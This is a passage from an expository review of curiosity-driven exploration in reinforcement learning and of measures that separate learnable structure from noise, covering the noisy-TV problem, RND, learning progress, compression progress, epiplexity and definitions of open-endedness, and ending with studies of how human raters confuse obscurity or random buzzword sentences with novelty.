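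Yuri Burda and colleagues then gave an agent a remote control that changed the picture on the screen, and IDF failed, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) recount in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. A screen the agent controls is also more distracting because the agent can trigger it, and collect the reward, from any room.

Burda and colleagues responded with random network distillation (RND). Instead of predicting what comes next, a network learns to reproduce the output of another network, whose random weights never change, for each image the agent sees. The error is high for unfamiliar images and falls as they repeat. This works against a television with a few channels, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that agents using RND still got trapped when the screen never showed the same picture twice, since every picture was unfamiliar.

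*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested RND in a maze of four rooms, one of which had an extra number that changed at random at every step. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a goal. The random number also made each position in the room count as many different states. The RND agent visited 91 percent of the maze's 371 states and the other agent 36 percent, so counting states would have made the distracted agent look like the better explorer. In this test, the distraction reduced success rates only slightly, by about 11 percent for RND and 8 percent for the other method.

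In other tests too, an agent can reach high coverage even if noise distracts it. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent covered every state of a 256-by-256 grid containing a noisy region. Full coverage shows that the agent could leave the region, but not how much time it wasted there.

The noisy-television problem can arise in games where nobody has deliberately added a source of noise. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves one. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an IDF agent kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because its model could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze. A version that discounted noise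 explored more but scored worse, so judging the agents by score would have favored the one that explored less.

### Bayesian surprise

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed to measure how far an observation moves the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each model M of the world, sees data D, and updates to P(M | D) by Bayes' theorem. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, summed over all the models:

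Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

Itti and Baldi (2009) write in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* that only data that substantially change beliefs are surprising, however rare the data are. They call their unit of surprise a "wow", which Barto and colleagues explain as a twofold change in the probability of a model. An observer who thought two models equally likely and is now certain of one has experienced one wow.

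An observer who is sure that a coin is fair has no beliefs left to change, so every toss has a Bayesian surprise of zero. For the conjurer's coin, suppose again that the observer starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After one head, a bias θ has a probability density of 2θ instead of 1. The average of log₂(2θ) over the new beliefs is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.28 bits. If 70 percent of the tosses then land heads, later tosses give these values:

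| Toss | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Any toss of a coin known to be fair | 1.00 | 0 |
| Conjurer's coin, first toss | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| After 100 tosses, heads | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| After 100 tosses, tails | 1.72 | 0.016 |
| After 200 tosses, heads | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| After 200 tosses, tails | 1.73 | 0.008 |

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits surprisal into Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains after the update. The first toss has 1 bit of surprisal, of which 0.28 bits are Bayesian surprise and 0.72 bits are remaining uncertainty. The first 200 tosses together have about 180 bits of surprisal, of which only about 3 concern the bias.

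*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes the same effect in television static and calls it the "snow-screen paradox". When static interrupts the news, a viewer revises several beliefs, perhaps about the channel or the aerial. The next frame of static is just as improbable as the first, but it barely changes the viewer's beliefs.

Noise does produce Bayesian surprise at first, because the observer has to learn that it is noise. For an observer who treats each of the 19,200 pixels on a 160-by-120 screen as a separate coin of unknown bias, the first frame of static gives about 5,350 bits of surprise, and after 200 frames the next one still gives about 68 bits. Surprise also adds up when beliefs move back and forth. For a single coin, a head followed by a tail gives 0.28 and then 0.38 bits, although the two tosses together move the observer's beliefs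 by only 0.18 bits. An observer may therefore accumulate a high total while learning little.

Some AI research assistants use Bayesian surprise to choose which hypotheses to test, but it is hard to calculate for agents that see images because an ordinary neural network has one set of weights and assigns no probabilities to other sets. Hou, An and Du (2025) note in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that the usual substitutes, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images. A rougher method trains several ordinary networks and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. With enough training, the networks should all predict the same gray for static, so the disagreement disappears, but the designer has to train several networks instead of one.

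### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues try to separate learning from luck with a single network. For each pixel, it predicts both a value ŝ and a variance σ̂², which is how widely it expects the true value s to scatter. The agent's reward is the average over all pixels of:

(s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

In static, the squared error of the best prediction is always 0.25. If the network has learned that the variance is also 0.25, and the weight η is 1, the reward is zero.

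Nobody can tell the network the true variance, so it has to learn that from its own errors. For one pixel, training minimizes:

(s − ŝ)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

A larger variance shrinks the first term, so the network can lower its loss on an error by treating it as noise. The second term limits this by penalizing larger variances. With λ = 1, the best variance equals the average squared error. With λ = 0.1, which the researchers used in grid mazes, the best variance is ten times the average squared error, and static would earn a strongly negative reward if they had not cut off rewards below zero. In two video games they kept λ at 1 but set η to 2, so an agent with a correct estimate would lose 0.25 for each pixel of static. These settings do more than remove the attraction of noise, and may also keep the agent away from learnable events near it.

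The method worked well against noise that the agent's own actions triggered. In mazes of four and six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer states when this action was available, while agents using the method were almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the researchers added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The method then beat RND, IDF and plain prediction error, although RND and IDF did better than the method when the extra action was unavailable.

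The method's weak point is its estimate of the noise. The variance that minimizes the training formula matches the network's average error, whatever its cause, so the method can treat something the network has not learned yet as unlearnable noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a clean subtraction. They add that such estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar data, so the reward could get worse as the agent moves further into new territory, where exploration needs it most. They also had to tune λ carefully in the six-room maze.

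A noise estimate also takes time to learn. Hou and colleagues compared methods on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 always leads to the same image and a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. The subtraction method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding both kinds of pair. Until then it gave the random pairs higher rewards, so an agent using it would have favored them.

### Learning progress

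Schmidhuber's own repair, in 1991, was to reward improvement in the predictor instead of error. Bhaskara and Wang write the simplest version as:

progress = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ₊₁)

Here θₜ₊₁ is the model after one training step on the latest observation. The reward requires no estimate of the noise, because it should be zero when the model cannot improve.

In practice, an agent rewarded for learning progress still gets some reward from noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a pixel of static and the pixel turns out white. A training step might move the prediction a tenth of the way toward the new value, to 0.55. This reduces the error on that pixel from 0.5 to 0.45, but the next frame is no easier to predict. The agent can collect a similar gain on every frame as long as the training steps stay that large. Avoiding this requires measuring progress on observations the model has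 not trained on.

Hou and colleagues do this in a method they call learning progress monitoring. The world model is updated at intervals, and its error on each new observation is recorded before it trains on it. A separate error model, g, learns what error the previous version of the world model would have made in the same situation. The reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one, with errors on a logarithmic scale:

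r = g(o, a) − log MSE

Here o is the current observation, a is the action, and MSE is the mean squared error of the current prediction. In static, the two errors are equal on average, so the reward scatters around zero. If an update halves the error at a doorway, the reward is log 2. Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions including Gaussian noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, the divergence that Itti and Baldi call Bayesian surprise. The reward and the gain are zero in the same cases. Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their proof doesn't show that the two always rise together. Under the proof, a large gain can't come with a tiny reward, but a large reward could still come with a tiny gain.

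On the handwritten digits, the reward for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 steps. Hou and colleagues then tested both kinds of television in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. In one test, a wall in the middle room always showed random pixels. In the other, the agent could trigger a random photograph by choosing to stand still. Their learning-progress agent visited the most states of any method in both tests, with 1,434 for the noisy wall and 1,340 for the photographs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states led with 1,276, while the averages reported for learning progress imply about 1,269. The learning-progress agent oddly explored more with noise than without it, but with only ten runs, some of these differences may be due to chance.

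A test based on the *Mountain Car* control problem shows the downside of the protection. The agent could freeze the car and receive random observations instead. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Cells reached, no noise (%) | Cells reached, triggered noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
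| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from remembered states (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Metric-based bonus (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| IDF | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress ranked fifth of seven without noise and first with it. It led disagreement among models by less than its own standard deviation of 14.6 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. IDF's drop from 90.9 to 12.8 percent is much too large to be due to chance.

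Results in Atari games were similar. The method that scored best on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* lost its entire score when idle actions produced random photographs, while the learning-progress method lost 3.9 percent. Learning progress also helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare. The agent using it began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Its exploration reward shrank as it ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when it entered a region it had never seen.

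Learning progress fails to distinguish meaningful novelty from noise when learning is slow. A beginner who reads one page of Hungarian barely improves, so would get about the same reward as for a page of random letters. An agent that moves on at that point will never find out that it could have learned to read Hungarian.

Forgetting causes a different error. When a network trains on one room, it may lose what it learned about an earlier one. The agent can then return to the earlier room, relearn it and collect the reward again. This looks like progress when measured only on the latest observation, but the model has just regained what it lost.

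Bhaskara and Wang start from the change in prediction error over everything the agent has seen. Recomputing this at every step would be too slow, so they approximate it as the current error on a transition minus the error that would remain on that transition after training had finished. A second network, the critic, estimates the remaining error during training. Setting the remaining error to zero gives plain prediction error, and setting it to the error after one training step gives the simple form of learning progress.

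In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random transitions, the world model became more accurate, and did so faster, with this reward than with prediction error, RND or visit counts. The critic inherits a fault because it learns from errors measured after the model has trained on the same observation. Averaging these errors makes the reward steadier but does not remove the small undeserved gain from static. The floor also includes whatever this network cannot learn. Bhaskara and Wang consider that an efficient use of a limited network, but it also means that structure too hard for the network counts as noise.

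### Compression progress

Schmidhuber proposes a more general measure. The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces it. The reward is the number of bits saved:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the history so far, p(t) and p(t+1) are the old and new compressors, and C is the number of bits each one needs to encode that history. Both compress the same history, so any loss on earlier data counts against an improvement on the latest data.

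Suppose the history is 1,000 coin tosses, stored at first as 1,000 bits. If the coin is fair, almost no record of its tosses can be shortened, and the reward is zero. If 700 tosses landed heads, a compressor that discovers the bias needs about 886 bits, and the agent earns about 114. If heads and tails simply alternate, a few dozen bits might be enough, and the reward is over 900. The agent earns these rewards only once, when it finds the pattern. Schmidhuber compares an agent that always sits in the dark with one that watches white noise. Both experiences are boring because neither agent can make progress: darkness is already perfectly compressible, and white noise can't be compressed.

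The calculation must include the length of the compressor itself. Otherwise a large network could appear to make enormous progress by memorizing every frame of static it has seen. Counting the memorized frames as part of the compressor's length removes this gain.

Compression can also reveal patterns that Bayesian surprise misses because the observer's models do not include them. For example, a simple statistical learner cannot predict the next digit of π better than chance, yet a very short program can compute all the digits. Finding that program would compress them enormously, but an observer who never looks for programs will treat them as noise. Here, what counts as interesting depends on the observer, as it does in a more recent formal definition of open-endedness.

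The main difficulty is practical. No general method can find the shortest program for given data, so a real agent uses a limited compressor and will miss some patterns. Testing each new compressor on the whole history is slow, and the delay makes it harder for the agent to tell which of its actions led to the reward. Schmidhuber lists avoiding this full test as an open problem. One of his variants adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so halving the time counts as much as saving one bit.

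Even a perfect measure of learning would not measure how valuable a discovery is. Canaan and colleagues imagine a space probe whose model predicts plenty of ore in one region and little in another, but the probe finds the opposite. Both discoveries may improve the model equally, but only the one in the second region leads to ore.

### Surprise search

Surprise search, an evolutionary method, rewards robots for departing from a predicted trend without distinguishing learning from chance. Gravina and colleagues group the robots' final positions in each generation into clusters and track how the center of each cluster moves. If a center was at (10, 20) two generations ago and at (14, 22) in the last one, the method predicts (18, 24) for the current one. It then scores each robot with the novelty-search formula, using predicted points in place of actual ones.

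The researchers ran both methods 100 times on each of four mazes designed to mislead a robot that simply heads for the exit. In the three hardest mazes, surprise search succeeded in 99, 99 and 67 runs, and novelty search in 93, 85 and 48. Surprise search was also significantly faster in the two hardest. On the 60 generated mazes, surprise search did better in 40 percent and novelty search in 8 percent.

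Two control experiments tested whether the predictions mattered. When the researchers replaced them with random points, the method never solved either of the two hardest mazes. When they instead measured distance from the current cluster centers, without any prediction, it succeeded in 88 and 39 runs, much like novelty search. So the advantage came from departing from a real trend. Gravina and colleagues suspect that this departure helps because the search can return to an old place with a different controller, but they have not shown this. The controllers also grew much larger than under novelty search, averaging 158 connections in the hardest maze compared with 42.

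Surprise search still cannot distinguish noise from meaningful novelty, because it rewards any departure from the prediction, whether or not the departure improves a model of the world. If robots stopped at random places, the cluster centers would shift erratically, the predictions would usually be wrong, and the scores could stay high long after novelty search had run out of new places. This limitation did not matter in these experiments because every maze had an exit, and a robot counted as a success only if it got there.

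## Structure that an observer can learn

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for finding a shorter description of what it has seen. Mathematicians had already used the length of the shortest possible description as a measure of complexity, but random noise scores highest on it. Later researchers have tried to split that description into patterns and random details, and to count only the patterns.

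### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. Using a different programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of language matters little for long strings.

A sequence of 1,000 coin tosses that alternates between heads and tails has high surprisal under a fair coin but low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print it.

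A program that outputs a random string has to contain the string itself, because the string has no pattern to use. The engineer's 400 random characters take about 2,628 bits to write down. Since there are far fewer short programs than strings, fewer than one such string in a million has a program 20 bits shorter than that. Both of the engineer's working sorting programs would need fewer bits at the same length, because real code is repetitive. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) argue in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that a measure of what is interesting should be low for both simple and random objects.

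Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, because no general method finds the shortest program. A file compressor such as gzip gives only an upper limit.

### Splitting the description in two

Sophistication, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov himself, splits the description of x into two parts. The first describes a set S of strings that share x's patterns, and the second picks x out of that set, which takes log₂|S| bits. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which the two parts together are almost as short as the shortest program:

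K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

Here c is a small allowance. For 1,000 coin tosses with 700 heads in no particular order, S can be the set of all sequences with exactly 700 heads. Stating the number 700 takes about 10 bits, and picking out the sequence from S takes about 876 more. Only the 10 bits, plus a short fixed program, count as structure. For a completely random string, S can be the set of all strings of that length, which takes very few bits to describe, so random noise has almost no sophistication.

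The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a similar split in 1996. They defined an object's effective complexity as the length of a concise description of its regularities, leaving out its random details.

Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces a string, rather than the program's length. Programs that print a stored random string or a thousand zeros finish quickly, so those strings are shallow. A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to run. Aaronson and colleagues object that some short, fast programs also produce intricate patterns, so running time is a doubtful measure of complexity.

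None of these measures is practical. Estimating sophistication means searching over possible sets and over ways to pick x out of each one. A slight increase in the allowance c can also make the measured sophistication drop from nearly the full length of the string to almost zero. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. *Two Problems for Sophistication* (Bloem et al.) argues that many versions of the idea are unsound and that measuring sophistication objectively may be impossible.

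### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure they could compute, and they tried it on a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is a square grid where each cell holds either coffee or cream, and all the cream starts in the top half. At each step, the program swaps two neighboring cells with different contents, continuing until the liquids have mixed completely.

The researchers estimated entropy by compressing the full grid with gzip. The compressed file kept growing as the liquids mixed, because recording the exact position of every particle took more and more bits. They estimated structure by compressing a blurred version of the grid. To blur it, they averaged the cells in a small square around each position and labeled each average as mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed. The size of this second file, which they call apparent complexity, was low for the two plain layers at the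 start. It rose while the cream spread unevenly, then fell once every part of the cup looked much the same.

A second version of the simulation showed that such a measure can easily count noise as structure. Its cream particles wander independently and can share a cell. Apparent complexity again rose and fell, although mathematically it should have stayed low. Independent particles spread so evenly that someone who knows the grid size and elapsed time can calculate nearly the whole blurred picture.

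The false structure came from the three labels. Where cream shades gradually into coffee, some row lies on the border between two labels. Tiny random differences flip its cells from one label to the other, and the compressor has to record every flip. The researchers switched to seven labels and moved borderline cells to the most common label in their row. The rise and fall then disappeared for the independent particles but remained for the swapping ones. They have not proved that the swapping version becomes complex, because compression gives only upper limits on complexity.

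Someone also has to decide which details to blur. In the coffee simulation, neighboring cells affect one another first, so averaging neighbors makes sense. The engineer has no equally natural way to decide which differences between two sorting programs are incidental.

Light-cone complexity, another measure, avoids blurring by measuring how much information a region's past gives about its future. Fresh static scores zero, because earlier frames don't help predict later ones. However, Aaronson and colleagues note that slowly changing noise scores high. If only one particle moves at each step in a fully mixed cup, the past predicts the near future very well because hardly anything has changed.

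### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues return to the two-part description but limit how much computing the observer can do. They call their measure epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It applies to a source of data, X, and considers every program P that can calculate probabilities for the data, and generate samples of its own, within a time limit T. The best program, P*, minimizes:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

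The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

Suppose the source produces n random bits. A program that treats every string as equally likely has a small fixed length, c, and encoding the data with it takes n bits, for a total of n + c. No program can encode the data in fewer than n bits on average, so the program that minimizes the total can be no longer than c. Uniform noise therefore has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A source that repeats one simple pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity.

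The time limit matters for data that only looks random. An observer with unlimited time could compress the output of a pseudorandom generator to little more than its short seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that if the generator is cryptographically secure, its output has almost maximum entropy and almost no structure for an observer with realistic computing power. They define realistic as polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Kolmogorov complexity with an added time limit would still rate the output as simple, because the generator itself is a short, fast program.

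Epiplexity describes a source or a large dataset. The engineer could use it to compare two systems that each write thousands of programs, but not to decide whether one surprising program was an accident.

### Reading structure from a learning curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. Their simpler method, prequential coding, records the network's loss on each new batch of data before the network trains on it. It then subtracts the final network's loss on the same batch and adds up the differences:

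S ≈ Σ [loss when first seen − loss under the final network]

On a graph of loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Three invented sources, with six batches each, show how it works:

| Source | Loss on each batch (bits) | Final loss | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One repeated pattern | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
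| Rich structure | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5 | 15 |

The network's final loss was high on both the random source and the rich one, so final loss alone would not separate them well. However, the network kept improving on the rich source but not on the random one.

The data has to be fresh, because a network that memorized repeated random strings would also show a falling loss.

Finzi and colleagues admit that this calculation is a heuristic. Their more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the gap between the two networks' predictions. It typically takes two to ten times as long as the heuristic. The heuristic usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly, so the heuristic's rankings are more trustworthy than its bit counts.

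The clearest experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, the only one of the three that gave high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short and involve no chance, yet these models could predict rule 30 no better than random noise.

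The order of the data can also change how much structure a model learns. The researchers trained models on chess games with the final board written either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and putting the board first gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. Models trained on the board-first order later did as well as the others on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead.

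In another comparison, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random, such as exact pixel values.

### Structure that serves no purpose

A source can contain a lot of learnable structure that doesn't help with the task at hand. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial datasets to show this. Dataset A had an elaborate, repetitive background and few clues to the answers on a later test, while dataset B had a plainer background and many clues. Dataset A scored higher on total learned structure in all three training runs. On the test, B led by 25 and 47 percentage points in two runs and trailed by less than one point in the third.

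This is weaker evidence against epiplexity than it first appears, because Li's score depends almost entirely on the network's best loss. It therefore rewards data that the network ends up predicting well, whereas epiplexity measures how much the network had to learn to make those predictions. But the general objection holds that a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task, as Finzi and colleagues also point out.

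Epiplexity may still predict usefulness on average. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each of the five largest parts of a text collection. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to score better across seven other tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. That correlation is based on only five points, and the team includes two of the researchers who proposed epiplexity. The team also used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the best existing method and 42.2 percent with no selection.

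Su and colleagues' most relevant test for telling novelty from noise used one model, the generator, to write training text for another, the learner. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither standard estimate provides a low-compute signal for each batch. The team therefore used an approximation that rewarded the generator when training on its latest batch helped the learner predict all the text generated so far. They compared this with two simpler rewards and measured the results with GPT-2, an older language model. Repetition is the share of repeated four-word sequences within a sample.

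| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 25.4 | 3.4% |
| Generator left untrained | 63.1 | 1.6% |
| Rewarded for the learner's overall gain | 58.2 | 0.7% |
| Rewarded for the learner's loss on the latest batch | 169.7 | 0.2% |
| Rewarded for predictable text | 5.8 | 46.8% |

The generator rewarded for the learner's loss drifted toward noise, and the one rewarded for predictability repeated itself. The epiplexity reward avoided both failures, but its text was still often ungrammatical, and the learner became slightly worse at predicting real text. After further training on language tasks, learners improved by similar amounts whichever generator's text they had used, so this experiment does not show that avoiding noise made the text more useful.

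### A definition of open-endedness

Epiplexity measures how much structure a source contains, but an open-ended system should also keep producing something new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. After seeing the first t outputs, the observer predicts the T-th output, where T > t, with loss ℓ(t, T).

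The system is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, every future output is followed by one that is even harder to predict:

for all t and all T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more outputs always makes each future output easier to predict:

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E stands for the average over any randomness in the outputs. Here is an invented example that fits both conditions, if the pattern continues:

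| Outputs seen so far | Loss on output 4 | Loss on output 5 | Loss on output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The losses rise along each row, which makes the system novel, and fall down each column, which makes it learnable.

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to a television showing uniform noise. The noise is learnable at first, because the observer gradually learns that every picture is equally likely. They say the system loses its novelty once the observer has learned this. Under the formula, however, the noise would never count as novel. Every future frame comes from the same distribution, so for any fixed t, even at the start, the expected loss is the same for all of them.

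In the second case, someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new kind of picture. Each change may surprise the observer, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable. It might not be novel under the formula either, since novelty requires later channels to become ever harder to predict. The definition correctly excludes the television in both cases.

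Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as their positive example. The outputs are the successive versions of its strategy during training. Trained versions won with moves that human professionals would rarely have chosen. People who studied its games could improve their own results, but it kept finding strategies that would beat even a person who had learned from the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues based this argument on the history of the game and did not measure the losses in the two formulas. The system also covers only Go, and learning from it does not guarantee finding every good strategy. Other researchers later beat programs of this type with simple strategies that even amateurs could learn.

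By the same reasoning, Hughes and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset. They allowed that a system could be open-ended if it uses a model to recombine ideas and has some outside way to check the results.

### Objections to the definition

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behavior without getting better at anything. For example, a system could invent an endless royal family tree with increasingly elaborate naming rules. A reader could learn the rules and still be surprised, but the family tree would be useless.

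Zhu and Van Roy propose counting only the information needed to earn a reward. The bit-equivalent of a level of reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose actions that reach it. Suppose an agent faces ten levers, each of which gives a fixed but unknown reward between 0 and 1. One pull can reveal a number with infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But identifying the best lever takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the agent soon has all the useful information. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising the average bit-equivalent of its rewards in proportion to time.

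This fills the gap that Li's experiment also exposed, but it requires a reward, which an agent exploring without a set goal may not have. And Zhu and Van Roy have worked it out only for simple repeated-choice problems.

The original definition is also hard to test. Its conditions cover every future output, but a real observer sees only a limited number. Estimating the averages would require running identical copies of the system. A single irrelevant output would violate learnability, because the loss must fall after every output. Hughes and colleagues admit that this requirement is strict and suggest requiring only that the loss usually falls. They also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a certain time.

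### The same output to different observers

Suppose the engineer encrypts a large library of novels with a secure cipher. To anyone without the key, the text looks like random characters, and studying one page does not help to predict the next. Encryption barely changes the library's Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program that contains the key can turn either version into the other. But for an observer without the key, the library's epiplexity drops to almost nothing, and it is no longer learnable in the sense that Hughes and colleagues use.

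An observer too weak to follow a strategy makes the same mistake even without encryption. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an average Go player watching AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. At some point AlphaZero's play becomes so unusual that the player can learn nothing more from it, although an expert still can. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would never find anything new in AlphaZero's play. Forgetting also limits what an observer can learn. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is, and will then find the article on the chain rule harder to understand.

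A stronger observer can find less structure than a weaker one. Finzi and colleagues trained two kinds of network on rule 54. One had to predict the final row directly, so it learned more and more of the shapes that the rule produces and how they collide. The other could work through the intermediate steps. Above a certain amount of computing power, the second network became the better predictor and its epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule itself.

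The verdict also depends on what the loss function measures. In another example from Hughes and colleagues, a research student reading a laboratory's papers ignores the fonts and studies the methods. A loss that measured fonts could reverse the verdict on the same papers. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. This prevents the observer from tailoring the loss to the outputs, but it gives no guidance on which loss to choose.

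Hughes and colleagues give two replies to the charge of subjectivity. The first is that people can test a claim of open-endedness by experiment once the observer is fixed. The second is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every possible program. The first reply is sound. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) acknowledges that the definition is subjective but adopts it, partly because it helps to identify risks to a particular observer. The second reply is less useful in practice, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. An observer that could would also be able to break the encryption, so agreement among such observers would not help a real one decide whether a strange output is encrypted or just noise.

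An observer can sometimes check a system's results without understanding how it reached them. The average player cannot explain AlphaZero's moves, but can still count its wins against professionals, earlier versions of itself and opponents who play at random.

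## How human and AI judges mistake variance for originality

Unlike games, poems, short stories and proposed research questions can't be scored by counting wins, so researchers ask people or language models to score them. Some of a judge's errors are random and would differ on another day. Others come from consistent preferences for something unrelated to originality, such as long words or an obscure style. Averaging scores from more judges reduces the random errors but not the errors caused by preferences that all the judges share.

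### Untrained readers and difficult poems

*Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2015) used human poetry to compare four published sets of criteria for judging creative computer programs. The researchers took 30 poems from *Poetry Magazine*, a leading American journal, 30 from small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from the beginners' section of a poetry forum, where they skipped any poem a moderator had praised. They then asked American crowd workers, who weren't required to have any training, to rate the poems on a scale from −4 to +4.

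| Criterion | *Poetry Magazine* | Small magazines | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Resembles other poems | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| Worth an effort to understand | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The raters scored the beginners' poems higher on most criteria and put the professionals' clearly ahead only on novelty. Careless or random scoring would not have produced such consistent differences, so the raters were reacting to something in the poems. Lamb and colleagues suspected they were reacting to difficulty. The professional poems allude to other works and leave much unsaid, and the magazine publishes a discussion guide to help its readers.

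Lamb and colleagues tested this with ten professional and ten amateur poems written for children. The preference for the amateur poems disappeared, and so did the difference in novelty ratings. They conclude that when untrained readers call a poem novel, they may mostly mean that they found it hard to understand. If so, these readers could also give a high novelty score to a program that wrote obscure nonsense.

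The other questions on a questionnaire also seem to have affected the ratings. Two of the four questionnaires asked about the poem's quality in the same words. The beginners led the professionals on quality by 1.17 points when the questionnaire also asked whether the poem resembled others, but by a statistically insignificant 0.55 when it also asked about novelty. Chance may explain part of the difference, but AI judges are also sensitive to wording.

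### Sentences assembled at random

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) showed people sentences that a program had made by randomly arranging buzzwords in a grammatical order, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first of four studies, nearly 300 people rated the profundity of such sentences at an average of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to the news report *Why people think total nonsense is really deep*. That is below the midpoint but well above the bottom of the scale, where sentences with no intended meaning belong. Later experiments used similar random phrases as titles for computer-generated abstract art. People found the art more profound with these titles than with none, while mundane titles made no difference.

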